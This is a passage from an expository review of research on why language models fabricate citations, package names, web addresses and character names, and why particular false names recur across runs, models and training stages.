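Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found a similar effect of recency in 331,809 citations from 13 models. The share of false citations rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Their prompts pushed the models to guess by requiring an exact number of references and forbidding an empty list.

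### Repeated citations are usually real

Naser found that citations a model repeats are more likely to be real, although the package studies might suggest that repetition is a reason for suspicion. Citations that appeared in only one of three runs matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, and those that appeared in at least two did so 88.9% of the time. Agreement between models was an even stronger sign. Titles that only one model gave were real in 16.5% of cases, compared with 87.4% for two models and 95.6% for three or more. Naser proposes both tests as filters for people who cannot look up every reference in a database.

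These results are compatible with persistent false package names because the two studies measured different things. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often false names recurred, and found that 43% returned in all ten reruns. Naser measured what share of the repeated citations were real. Most repeated citations can be real even if some false ones return every time, as long as real citations also return often and outnumber the persistent false ones.

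The values in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a model gives 1,000 different citations on a well-covered topic, of which 600 are real. Each real citation has a 0.6 chance of returning in a second run. A tenth of the false citations are persistent, each with a 0.9 chance of returning, and the rest are one-off errors, each with a 0.02 chance. The second topic in the table has the same chances of return, but only 100 of its 1,000 citations are real.

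| | Well-covered topic, first run | Returned | Thinly covered topic, first run | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 600 | 360 | 100 | 60 |
| False, one-off | 360 | 7 | 810 | 16 |
| False, persistent | 40 | 36 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 1,000 | 403 | 1,000 | 157 |
| Share real | 60% | 89% | 10% | 38% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a citation is real by the strength of the new evidence:

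odds after returning = odds before × P(return | real) / P(return | false)

A false citation returns with an average probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108, so returning multiplies the odds that a citation is real by 0.6 / 0.108, or about 5.6, on both topics. Those odds rise from 1.5 to 8.3 on the well-covered topic. On the thinly covered one they rise from 0.11 to 0.62, so a repeated citation is still more likely to be false than real. Persistent fabrications make up more than 80% of the false citations that return on both topics.

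Agreement between models works the same way, as long as the models make different mistakes. But Churilov's 104 false package names would pass a test that required five models to agree.

Naser's filters may also work less well in practice than the published figures suggest. A model that chooses from a supplied list will give real titles, often the same ones in every run, and other models will choose them too. Naser does not report the filters' results separately for prompts that relied on memory alone. The strict threshold, however, makes the filters look less accurate than they are, since some of the repeated citations that failed it were probably real papers with a wrong detail.

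Xu and colleagues provide a second test with no list to choose from. They ran each prompt several times and measured how stable the titles were:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles) / (total number of citations)

If a model gives the same ten titles in each of twelve runs, its stability is 1 − 10/120, or about 0.92. Valid citations were more stable than false ones in all 13 models. GPT-5 averaged 0.51 for valid citations and 0.04 for false ones. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, each of which named an example paper from the field. Several of the valid papers that models cited most often are obscure and recent, such as one on traffic engineering for satellite networks, and were probably the examples.

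In the same data, the four models with the lowest false rates (DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max, all below 25%) had the most stable false citations, with averages between 0.18 and 0.23. None of the other nine exceeded 0.10. One possible explanation is that a model that has learned more real papers makes fewer random errors, so persistent errors form a larger share of the remainder. Another is checking errors like those that inflated Churilov's list of shared names, which would make up a larger share of the count when a model fabricates few citations. Xu and colleagues checked 400 supposedly false citations by hand and found eight that they should not have counted, but they did not report the results for each model.

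If the first explanation is right, repetition will become a weaker sign of truth as models improve. Training a model on the citations it repeats most consistently would also be risky, because that would reinforce its persistent fabrications along with real references.

### Famous papers and mixed memories

Models probably repeat real citations because those citations appear many times in their training data. Niimi tested this idea by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computing topics and checking all 100 by hand. For the 81 that existed, Niimi converted the generated and correct references into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured their similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75).

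Niimi describes two thresholds in a paper's citation count. At around 90 citations, the model begins to shift from assembling a plausible reference to recalling a specific one. Above roughly 1,000, it reproduces most references almost word for word, including long author lists. Errors in references to the most cited papers mostly involved numbers such as the volume or year, whereas references to less cited papers often had the wrong authors as well.

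The general trend is plausible, but the thresholds are rough. The figure of 90 comes from fitting a curve to 81 points, and the published upper threshold of 1,248 is the citation count of the least cited paper in the near-perfect group. Niimi's comparison of references by citation count is also weaker than it looks. References with above-median citation counts averaged 1.245 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.725 for the rest. But the comparison includes all 100 references, and the 19 invented papers scored 0 by definition. If all 19 were in the low group because nobody had cited them, removing them raises that group's average to about 1.16, close to the high group's 1.245.

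The request format probably added to the fabrication. In an earlier version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi acknowledges that requiring structured output with no explanation effectively prevented the model from saying "I don't know".

A model can make mistakes even when citing a famous paper. The most cited paper among the errors in Niimi's study was a review of generative adversarial networks (a method for generating images) with 19,612 citations, and the model got some of its details wrong. Several famous papers and surveys on that subject have similar titles, and Niimi suggests that the model mixed their details, an effect called interference. Since each of these papers is strongly memorized, the model might well produce the same mixture from run to run. Niimi asked about each topic only once, so the study cannot show whether it does.

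In the larger test in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, models were also more accurate on well-known papers. Even with web search, accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Weak memory explains only part of this gap. Among AI papers published after GPT-5's knowledge ended in October 2024, the model's accuracy still fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, probably because search engines had indexed fewer of the newest papers.

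### The same false reference in many papers

In most of the cases that researchers have traced, a false reference appeared in several published papers because people or databases copied it, rather than because models kept inventing it.

Xu and colleagues extracted 2.2 million citations from 56,381 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and manual checks confirmed that 739 were invalid. The most widespread invalid citation, which appeared in 16 papers, gave the wrong title for the real paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, returns that wrong title. So authors could repeat the error without using a language model or copying from each other.

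Databases can do the same for papers that do not exist. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a fictitious 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two real papers cite. Google Scholar can create an entry from reference lists alone, so one fabricated citation may be enough to produce a record that other authors then find and trust. Sakai and colleagues also describe a real paper whose database record has the wrong preprint number, an error that has spread to hundreds of citations.

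Ansari found that a fabricated reference in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, about estimating depth in images, had already appeared in the first version of a 2024 preprint by other researchers, who later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from the preprint and reproduced it, and calls this "contamination inheritance". But the preprint appeared shortly before the conference papers were written, so a model had little time to train on it. The NeurIPS authors may have copied the reference, a search tool may have found it, or both groups may have used a model that invents it.

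An investigator can distinguish copying from reinvention by looking for the earliest appearance of the reference and comparing the arbitrary details. Two papers that omit the same author or give the same impossible page number probably have a common source. The best evidence for reinvention would be a model that repeatedly produces the reference with search turned off, even though its training ended before the reference first appeared anywhere, because that model cannot have copied it.

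The same test applies to court filings that cite non-existent cases. If two filings cite the same false case, a model could have produced the citation in each, or one lawyer could have copied it from the other's filing. Once the press has reported a false case, later citations reveal little about its origin, because both lawyers and models may have drawn on the coverage.

The number of papers with false references has grown quickly, which creates more material to copy. Sakai and colleagues found false references in 20 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 from the same conferences in 2025.

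### Real websites, invented pages

In false web addresses, as in false citations, the common part tends to be right and the unique part wrong. The programming language Go provides a clear example because it identifies packages by web address, such as `github.com/someone/tide-reader`. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, asked five Qwen models for the commands that install Go packages. Most of the addresses were on github.com or golang.org, both real hosts for Go code, but more than half of the GitHub addresses did not work. The models also struggled to produce a valid path, the part of the address after the host name, on other real hosts.

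Haque and colleagues also tested compressed versions of the models, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. With 4-bit weights, the smallest model's false rate on one set of prompts rose from 53.6% to 98.8%, but a larger model's false rate fell from 34.0% to 10.2% on another set. All five models are small. The researchers tested the addresses only by requesting them over the web, and they note that Go can sometimes install a package from an address that does not respond to such a request.

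*Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026), a study of how AI models describe brands, found a similar split in 946 sources that it classed as fabricated. The host responded in 68.5% of cases and returned a "page not found" error in 50.5%. The study also cites an estimate that 3% to 13% of the web addresses language models write are hallucinated. Fabrication appears to be more common on subjects with little coverage, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

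A dead link may have worked when the model was trained, so it is not always a fabrication. If several models give the same dead address, they may all have learned it from old web pages, and an investigator should look for it in an archive such as the Wayback Machine before concluding that the models invented it. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* searched a live web index for 73 false addresses of regulatory documents and found none of them. This is weaker evidence of fabrication than finding none in an archive, because a live index also drops deleted pages.

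None of these three studies reports how often the same false address returns when a prompt is rerun. Spira and colleagues found that false repository addresses recur across prompts and models, but there is no equivalent of Churilov's count for the wider web. A future study should measure repetition of the host and the path separately. Almost any two lists of Go packages will share github.com, so only a repeated path would show that a model keeps producing the same false address.

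## Tracing fabricated people to the training that favours them

Invented people are better evidence of where in a model's training false names come from than packages, citations and web addresses are. Counts of those show which false names recur, but very little about their origin. When a user asks for a fictional expert or a short story, models use a few names so often that a small sample is enough to find them. Researchers can then search for those names in the model's training text, if its developer has published that text.

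### The favourite names of each model family

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT to invent scientists and other experts. They used sets of 30 different prompts at temperature 1. One set asked for one person, another for two and a third for three. They gave the third set only to Claude and Gemini.

The most common names differed by model family. Claude's was Elena Vasquez, who appeared in up to 67% of single-person answers and often had a colleague called Marcus Chen when the prompt asked for two people. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of single-person answers and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of two-person answers. GPT's was Elara Voss, who appeared in at most 23% of single-person answers and had no regular partner.

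The favourite names also changed between versions. Elena Rodriguez, apparently an older default, appeared in 5 of Claude Opus 4's 30 single-person answers but in none from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or any later version. The table converts the published percentages for Claude into numbers of answers out of 30. The expected column shows how many answers would contain both names if they appeared independently.

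| Claude version | Vasquez, one-person prompts | Vasquez, two-person prompts | Chen, two-person prompts | Both, expected | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
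| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Brzozowski and Chung infer from the decline that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the names. However, the one-person counts rise again after Sonnet 4.5, and a change in training data could alter a model's default names without anyone intending it. The paper also gives Sonnet 4's rate for Elena Vasquez as 66%, 67% and 73% in different places. The first two correspond to 20 answers out of 30, but 73% would be 22, perhaps from another run or prompt set.

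### Do the names come in pairs?

Brzozowski and Chung claim that the names appear together far more often than chance would predict. For Sonnet 4, the evidence is weak. The names appeared in 60% and 30% of two-person answers, so if they were independent, both would appear in 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%. Both appeared in seven of the 30 answers (23%), a difference of fewer than two answers, and randomly shuffling the names among the answers would produce at least seven overlaps 19% of the time. The evidence is stronger for Opus 4, where both names appeared in 20% of answers against about 10% expected, and shuffling would produce that much overlap only 1.5% of the time. Across all nine versions, the names appeared together 26 times against an expected 12.8, which is very unlikely to be chance.

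Differences between the prompts could still explain the excess. If Opus 4 used its favourite names only in answer to half of the prompts, such as those that call for a detailed biography, the rates for Vasquez and Chen within that half would be 73% and 53%. Independent choices would then put both names in 39% of those answers, or about 20% of all answers, which is the observed figure. Combining the results from the nine versions does not remove this problem, because they all received the same prompts. A researcher could settle the question by running each prompt many times and testing whether the two names appear independently in the answers to that prompt.

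The type of character also matters. Marcus Chen appeared in none of Sonnet 4's one-person answers but in 9 of its 30 two-person answers. Brzozowski and Chung also cite a test by the blogger Jochen Voss, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen in all 100 runs.

Thirty answers are enough to identify a default as strong as Aris Thorne, which appeared in 93% of them (95% confidence interval roughly 79% to 98%), but too few to measure a pair's rate precisely. The pair appeared in 23% of Sonnet 4's answers, with an interval of about 12% to 41%. It appeared in none of Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers, but that is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so the pair may not have disappeared from that model.

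### When a fictional name becomes a false author

All of these prompts asked for fictional people, so Elena Vasquez was a correct answer. The name becomes a fabricated identifier only when someone presents Vasquez as a real author or expert.

Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a CERN-operated research repository that issues working DOIs, for two journal titles that do not exist in Crossref, a large index of scholarly publications. They found 1,655 records presented as papers from those journals. The uploaders had entered publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration timestamps, which users cannot alter, show that 99% of the records were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search did not use her name.

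The link to a particular model is less certain. Vasquez's 77 papers are under 5% of the total, and the next most frequent author, Liam Chen with 74, was not a default in any model the researchers tested. People can also spread a name without using a model. One website component for customer reviews uses Elena Vasquez as a placeholder, so the name can appear on any site whose owner forgets to replace it.

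The Zenodo records therefore show people using a name typical of language models to make false papers look real, but not a model offering Elena Vasquez to someone who wants real literature. An investigator could test for that by asking models for existing experts or papers in many fields and counting how often the names that models favoured in the fiction prompts appear.

### Looking for the names in training data

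A name might become a default because it is common in the fiction that models train on. Brzozowski and Chung describe two such proposals. Guillaume Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions in a science-fiction dataset. Max Read suggested that Elara Voss combines the names of two video-game characters, Lilian Voss and Elara Dorne, which would make the name a recombination like `tide-reader`. Neither proposal shows how much those sources contributed to a model's training.

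Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ran a more direct test in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collecting 20,000 stories from four models with prompts as simple as "Write a story". Overall, Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias came mainly from Gemini, Mara from GPT-5.4-mini and Elara from OLMo 3, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely used any of the three.

The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 3, publishes the model's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could compare how often each name appeared per million words in several kinds of text.

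| Name | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data | Stories OLMo wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |

They conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain the repetition. Only 3.8% of the post-training stories contain any of 11 words typical of the models' stories, and that list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor" as well as the names.

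Frequency may still explain which name OLMo prefers. The three names have the same order of frequency in the post-training stories as in OLMo's own stories, but the opposite order in the novels and the pretraining fiction. With only three names, a random order would match one time in six. The typical words also appear in a larger share of stories at each later stage of training, from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

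The popularity of names among real people poorly explains which names models favour. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. In every language except French, none of the models' five most common names was among the top five in the matching name registry. Even in French, Leo accounted for 16.6% of characters but 0.7% of births.

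### How preference training magnifies a small lead

In preference training, developers collect people's judgements of competing answers and train the model towards answers that such people would rate highly. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that raters also reward text for being typical. It models the reward r for an answer y to a prompt x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

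Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, π_ref is its probability under the model before preference training, α is the strength of the bias towards typical text, and ε is noise. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Both are above zero, so raters tended to give the more typical answer a higher overall score even when the two were equally correct.

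Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The distribution π* that best balances reward against this penalty is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If all the candidate names are equally good, the second factor is the same for each and cancels. Suppose the original model gives Elena Vasquez a probability of 10% and 45 other names 2% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them (γ = 2) raises hers to 36%, and cubing them (γ = 3) raises it to 74%. Sampling from the original model at a temperature of 1/γ would narrow the distribution in the same way, but this change is in the model's weights, so it remains when a user sets the temperature to 1.

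The OLMo figures fit this pattern fairly well. Elara is 2.0 times as common as Elias in the post-training stories and 7.4 times as common in OLMo's output. Elias is 2.4 times as common as Mara in the post-training stories and 10.5 times as common in the output. An exponent of about 2.7 roughly reproduces both increases. This evidence is only suggestive, because three names allow only one check and the formula starts from the model's earlier probabilities rather than from word counts.

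Sharpening also implies that if a developer removes a model's favourite name, the model will repeat other names instead. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this by telling each model to avoid its 20 most common names. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, averaged over 19 models, so the ban removed most of the repetition. But the chance that they shared a name outside the banned 20 rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Google's Gemma, for example, began to use Hemlock repeatedly. The share of English-language characters with a name from the US registry also fell, from 52.2% to 20.2%. Banning a false package name could likewise lead a model to produce another false one.

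### Where training narrows the output

Preference training is only one of the stages that reduce variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of OLMo 3 saved after each stage. They generated 16 answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

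| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples from just two other models. The Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources and lost more of its variety later. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, but the comparison is imperfect because the Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model. Switching off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore its variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that supervised fine-tuning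 does not inherently narrow output, and that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match.

These studies measured variety in general, so they cannot show when a particular name became a default. Neither can research on similarity between models. *Artificial Hivemind* found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to the same open-ended questions. It suggests shared data or synthetic text as possible causes but tests neither.

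Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, that study's threshold for convergence. They also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over many less common images. A sharpened distribution would produce this pattern of one dominant answer and a long tail. The tail also shows that at least some of the models can still produce the alternatives.

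### Synthetic text carries names between models

Developers often train models on text that another model wrote, and that text can include names the other model often makes up. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) traced one case from the training documents to the new model's output. They examined models that other researchers had trained on documents containing deliberately false facts about five unrelated topics. Claude Sonnet had written the documents and repeatedly made up an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appeared in 24.6% to 56.0% of the documents for four of the topics, including drug approval and Roman concrete, although she was not one of the facts that the researchers who trained the models wanted to teach.

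After training on these documents, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models produced her name. Depending on the model and topic, it appeared in 3 to 40 of 50 generations that started from a minimal prompt, such as the word "The". An ordinary user would see her name less often, because the method used to generate these texts amplifies whatever the training added. At each step, it doubles the log-probability that the trained model gives a token and subtracts the log-probability that the original model gives the same token.

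How often a name appears in the training documents does not fully explain how often models produce it. Dr. Rodriguez appeared in 0.5% of the documents about cake baking but in 49% of the outputs from models trained on them. Brzozowski and colleagues still show that a default name from one company's model can enter other companies' models through training text. The same process might contribute to the package names that several companies' models share, but nobody has traced one of those names in this way.

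### Memorizing a fabrication during training

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to repeat its own mistakes. The model generates answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Many developers reward only the final answer, so if a model writes a false statement in its reasoning but still answers correctly, training rewards the whole text, including the false statement.

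Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether this makes models memorize the false statements. They trained six open models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, one covering general knowledge and the other stories and articles. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the model's own false claim as one of four options. They then gave these questions to copies of the model saved at nine points in training.

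The memorization score for a false statement h is the average recall after the model was trained on it, minus the recall just before:

m(h) = [1 / (T − p)] × Σⱼ a(Mⱼ, h) − a(Mₚ, h), with j running from p + 1 to T

Here Mₚ is the last copy saved before the update, T is the final copy, and a is 1 if a copy picks the false claim and 0 otherwise. If none of the copies before the update pick the false claim and half of those after it do, the score is 0.5, or 50 percentage points.

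Recall rose by an average of 4.83 points for false statements from rewarded answers, but by only 0.17 points for false statements that Atmakuru and Goyal extracted from answers to questions outside the training. This difference rules out a general increase in the models' confidence as the main cause. It does not completely separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the question, because the comparison questions had neither. The probability of writing the false statement also rose sharply after the update, so the effect does not depend on the multiple-choice format.

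The models memorized false statements they later retracted in their reasoning about as strongly as those they left uncorrected, with a gap of at most 0.18 points. Memorization was also stronger for harder questions. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rewards for other answers to the same question, so a rare success counts for more. In a group of eight answers scored right or wrong, a single correct answer gets a weight of √7, or about 2.6, while seven correct answers each get √(1/7), or about 0.4.

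A penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the score by only 0.52 points, and recall generally stayed level through a second round of training. The models also became less likely to reject their own false claims. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", the rate at which the models chose it fell by 7.23 points on average after the update.

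This mechanism could turn a one-off invented name into a persistent one. If a model's reasoning attributes a fact to a paper by an invented author, Elena Vasquez, and the final answer is correct, the reward would reinforce the false attribution too. But the experiment tested false statements in general, and it had the model pick a claim from four options, which is much easier than writing a name unprompted. The mechanism also doesn't directly explain why several models share the same names, since each model is trained on its own errors. To connect the mechanism to a recurring name, a researcher would need to record every invented name in the rewarded reasoning and check whether each becomes more common in free-form answers to unrelated prompts.

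## Estimating how many false names a limited memory must accept

Even if training text contained no false names and training never rewarded one, a model would probably still fabricate some, because the text cannot cover every real name and a model with limited memory cannot perfectly separate the names it has seen from similar strings. Theorists have quantified both effects, but only the second helps explain why the same false name keeps returning.

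### Writing a valid name is at least as hard as recognizing one

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given string is valid. Half of the test strings are valid and appear as often as they do in real text. The other half are errors, picked evenly from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every string a probability. It counts as accepting a string if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is:

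err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test strings it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between the share of accepted strings in the model's output and their share in real text.

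The proof adds up the effects of two kinds of mistake. Suppose the model accepts 5% of the false strings. Each accepted string has a probability above 1/|E|, so these false strings make up at least 5% of the model's output. Suppose the model also rejects valid strings that make up 20% of real text. If δ is zero, strings it rejects must also make up 20% of its output. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the 20% must be false. With 1,000 false strings for every valid one, |V|/|E| is 0.1%, so the model fabricates at least 5% + 19.9% = 24.9% of the time. The formula gives the same figure, because the misclassification rate is half of 5% plus half of 20%, or 12.5%.

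Pretraining tends to make δ small. If accepted strings made up too little of a model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training tends to raise them. Fabrication is still not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Post-training can also sacrifice calibration. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) miscalibrated models to concentrate probability on well-learned facts, and hallucination fell.

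### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training divided by the number of training examples, N. As an invented example, the training text might contain 100 million statements that link a paper to its DOI.

| Times each DOI appears | Papers | Statements |
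|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 million | 15 million |
| 2 | 10 million | 20 million |
| 13 | 5 million | 65 million |
| Total | 30 million | 100 million |

Half of the papers are singletons, but the singleton rate is 15% because it is measured as a share of statements. Alan Turing devised this ratio to estimate how often the next observation will be something new. If 15% of the statements concern a paper mentioned nowhere else, about 15% of further statements should concern papers that the text has not covered. A calibrated model will answer questions about those papers as readily as the others, and almost all of its answers will be wrong because their DOIs cannot be worked out from the text. The model may still give the correct DOI for every singleton, since singletons are used only to estimate how much the text leaves out.

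The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

In this formula, |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is enormous for DOIs. With 100 million statements, the third term is 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model must be wrong at least 13.5% of the time. With one million statements in the same proportions, that term would rise to 11.8 points and the bound would fall to 3.2%, so the theorem is informative only for large collections of facts.

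The singleton bound does not cover facts that appear often in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in Nature, contrasts birthdays with country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. Publications may be more like capitals. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who introduced the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. They conclude that it is not statistically necessary for models to invent titles, and suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. DOIs probably appear less often than titles, so the bound may explain more of the errors in DOIs.

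Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model gives some probability to statements outside its training data. Their proof, like the original, assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The singleton bound also predicts little recurrence. It sets a minimum on the total probability of false answers, but a calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would spread its guesses across the year and give any one date about once in 365 attempts. This resembles the false package names that never reappeared when Spracklen and colleagues reran their prompts, but not the 43% that reappeared every time.

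### When the model has seen every real name

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) assume perfect training data and treat every string outside the known list as false. This removes the problem of unseen facts, so a model with enough memory would make no mistakes. The real names are a random selection from a vast set of plausible strings, and the model has to judge from memory whether a given string is one of them. Computer scientists call this membership testing and have long used compact data structures called filters to do it. Filters such as the Bloom filter accept every string on a list, but also a small share of strings that are not on it.

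The model gives each string a confidence between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of these scores for real names and μ_N the distribution for false ones. When real names are a tiny share of all plausible strings, the memory needed is:

bits per real name ≥ KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) × log₂[μ_K(x) / μ_N(x)]

The sum is over the possible scores x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two distributions are. A model therefore needs more memory to separate real names from false ones more sharply.

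Guo and Li then ask which scores use memory most efficiently under logarithmic loss, the usual training objective, which charges −ln x for a real name and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. There is a single best solution. Every real name gets the same high confidence, most false names get zero, and a fraction q of the false names get exactly the same confidence as the real ones. The cost then simplifies to:

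bits per real name = log₂(1/q)

The logarithm can be derived from a search for a suitable rule. Suppose there is a long numbered list of rules, each of which accepts a random fraction q of all strings. A given rule accepts all n real names with probability qⁿ, so finding one that does means searching about (1/q)ⁿ rules. Writing down that rule's number takes n × log₂(1/q) bits. Halving the share of false names that the model accepts therefore takes one extra bit for every real name.

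In this ideal solution, a confidence threshold cannot remove the errors, because any threshold that rejects one of the accepted false names also rejects every real name. Using the memory differently can help. If the model only has to answer yes or no, and may reject a share f of the real names, the cost is:

bits per real name = (1 − f) × log₂[(1 − f) / q] + f × log₂[f / (1 − q)]

With ten bits per name, a memory that accepts every real name must also accept 1 in 1,024 false ones. If it rejects a tenth of the real names, that rate falls to about 1 in 3,200. Logarithmic loss discourages rejecting real names, because the penalty for giving one zero confidence is infinite. Accepting some false names with high confidence is therefore optimal under that loss, but a developer who would rather miss real names than accept false ones could choose a different objective.

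### Ten bits per name

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 packages, and there are 1,000 plausible but unregistered names for each, or 100 million in total. A model that uses ten bits of memory for each real name accepts 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of the false ones. That comes to about 98,000 false names, almost as many as the real ones, because there are a thousand times as many false names to accept.

This calculation slightly overstates the problem because the simple formula assumes that real names are a negligible share of plausible strings. With exactly 1,000 false names for each real one, a complete list would need only about 11.4 bits per name, so ten bits is nearly enough. The last column of the table uses Guo and Li's more exact expression for a finite set of strings.

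| Bits per real name | Error rate, simple formula | False names accepted per real name, simple formula | False names accepted per real name, finite set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 31 | 31 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The result depends heavily on how many false names are plausible, which nobody has measured for packages. If there were a million plausible false names for each real one, a complete list would take about 21.4 bits per name, and a memory with ten bits per name would accept nearly 1,000 false names for each real one.

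The theorem also covers which names a model accepts, not how often it writes them. A model might accept 98,000 false names but rarely write most of them. Half of its suggestions would be false if it wrote every accepted name equally often, but popular packages appear in answers far more often than obscure ones.

### How much memory models spend on names

Ten bits per name may be a significant demand even for a model with billions of weights. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for arbitrary facts is much smaller than the number of weights suggests. Grammar and other regularities improve predictions more, so the model learns them first, and the methods developers use to prevent overfitting also discourage memorization. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic biographies, in which a model with about 253 million weights was only about 40% accurate on people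 who appeared four times in training.

Guo and Li also tested the theory by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. The models gave some false strings the same high confidence as real ones, and used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates.

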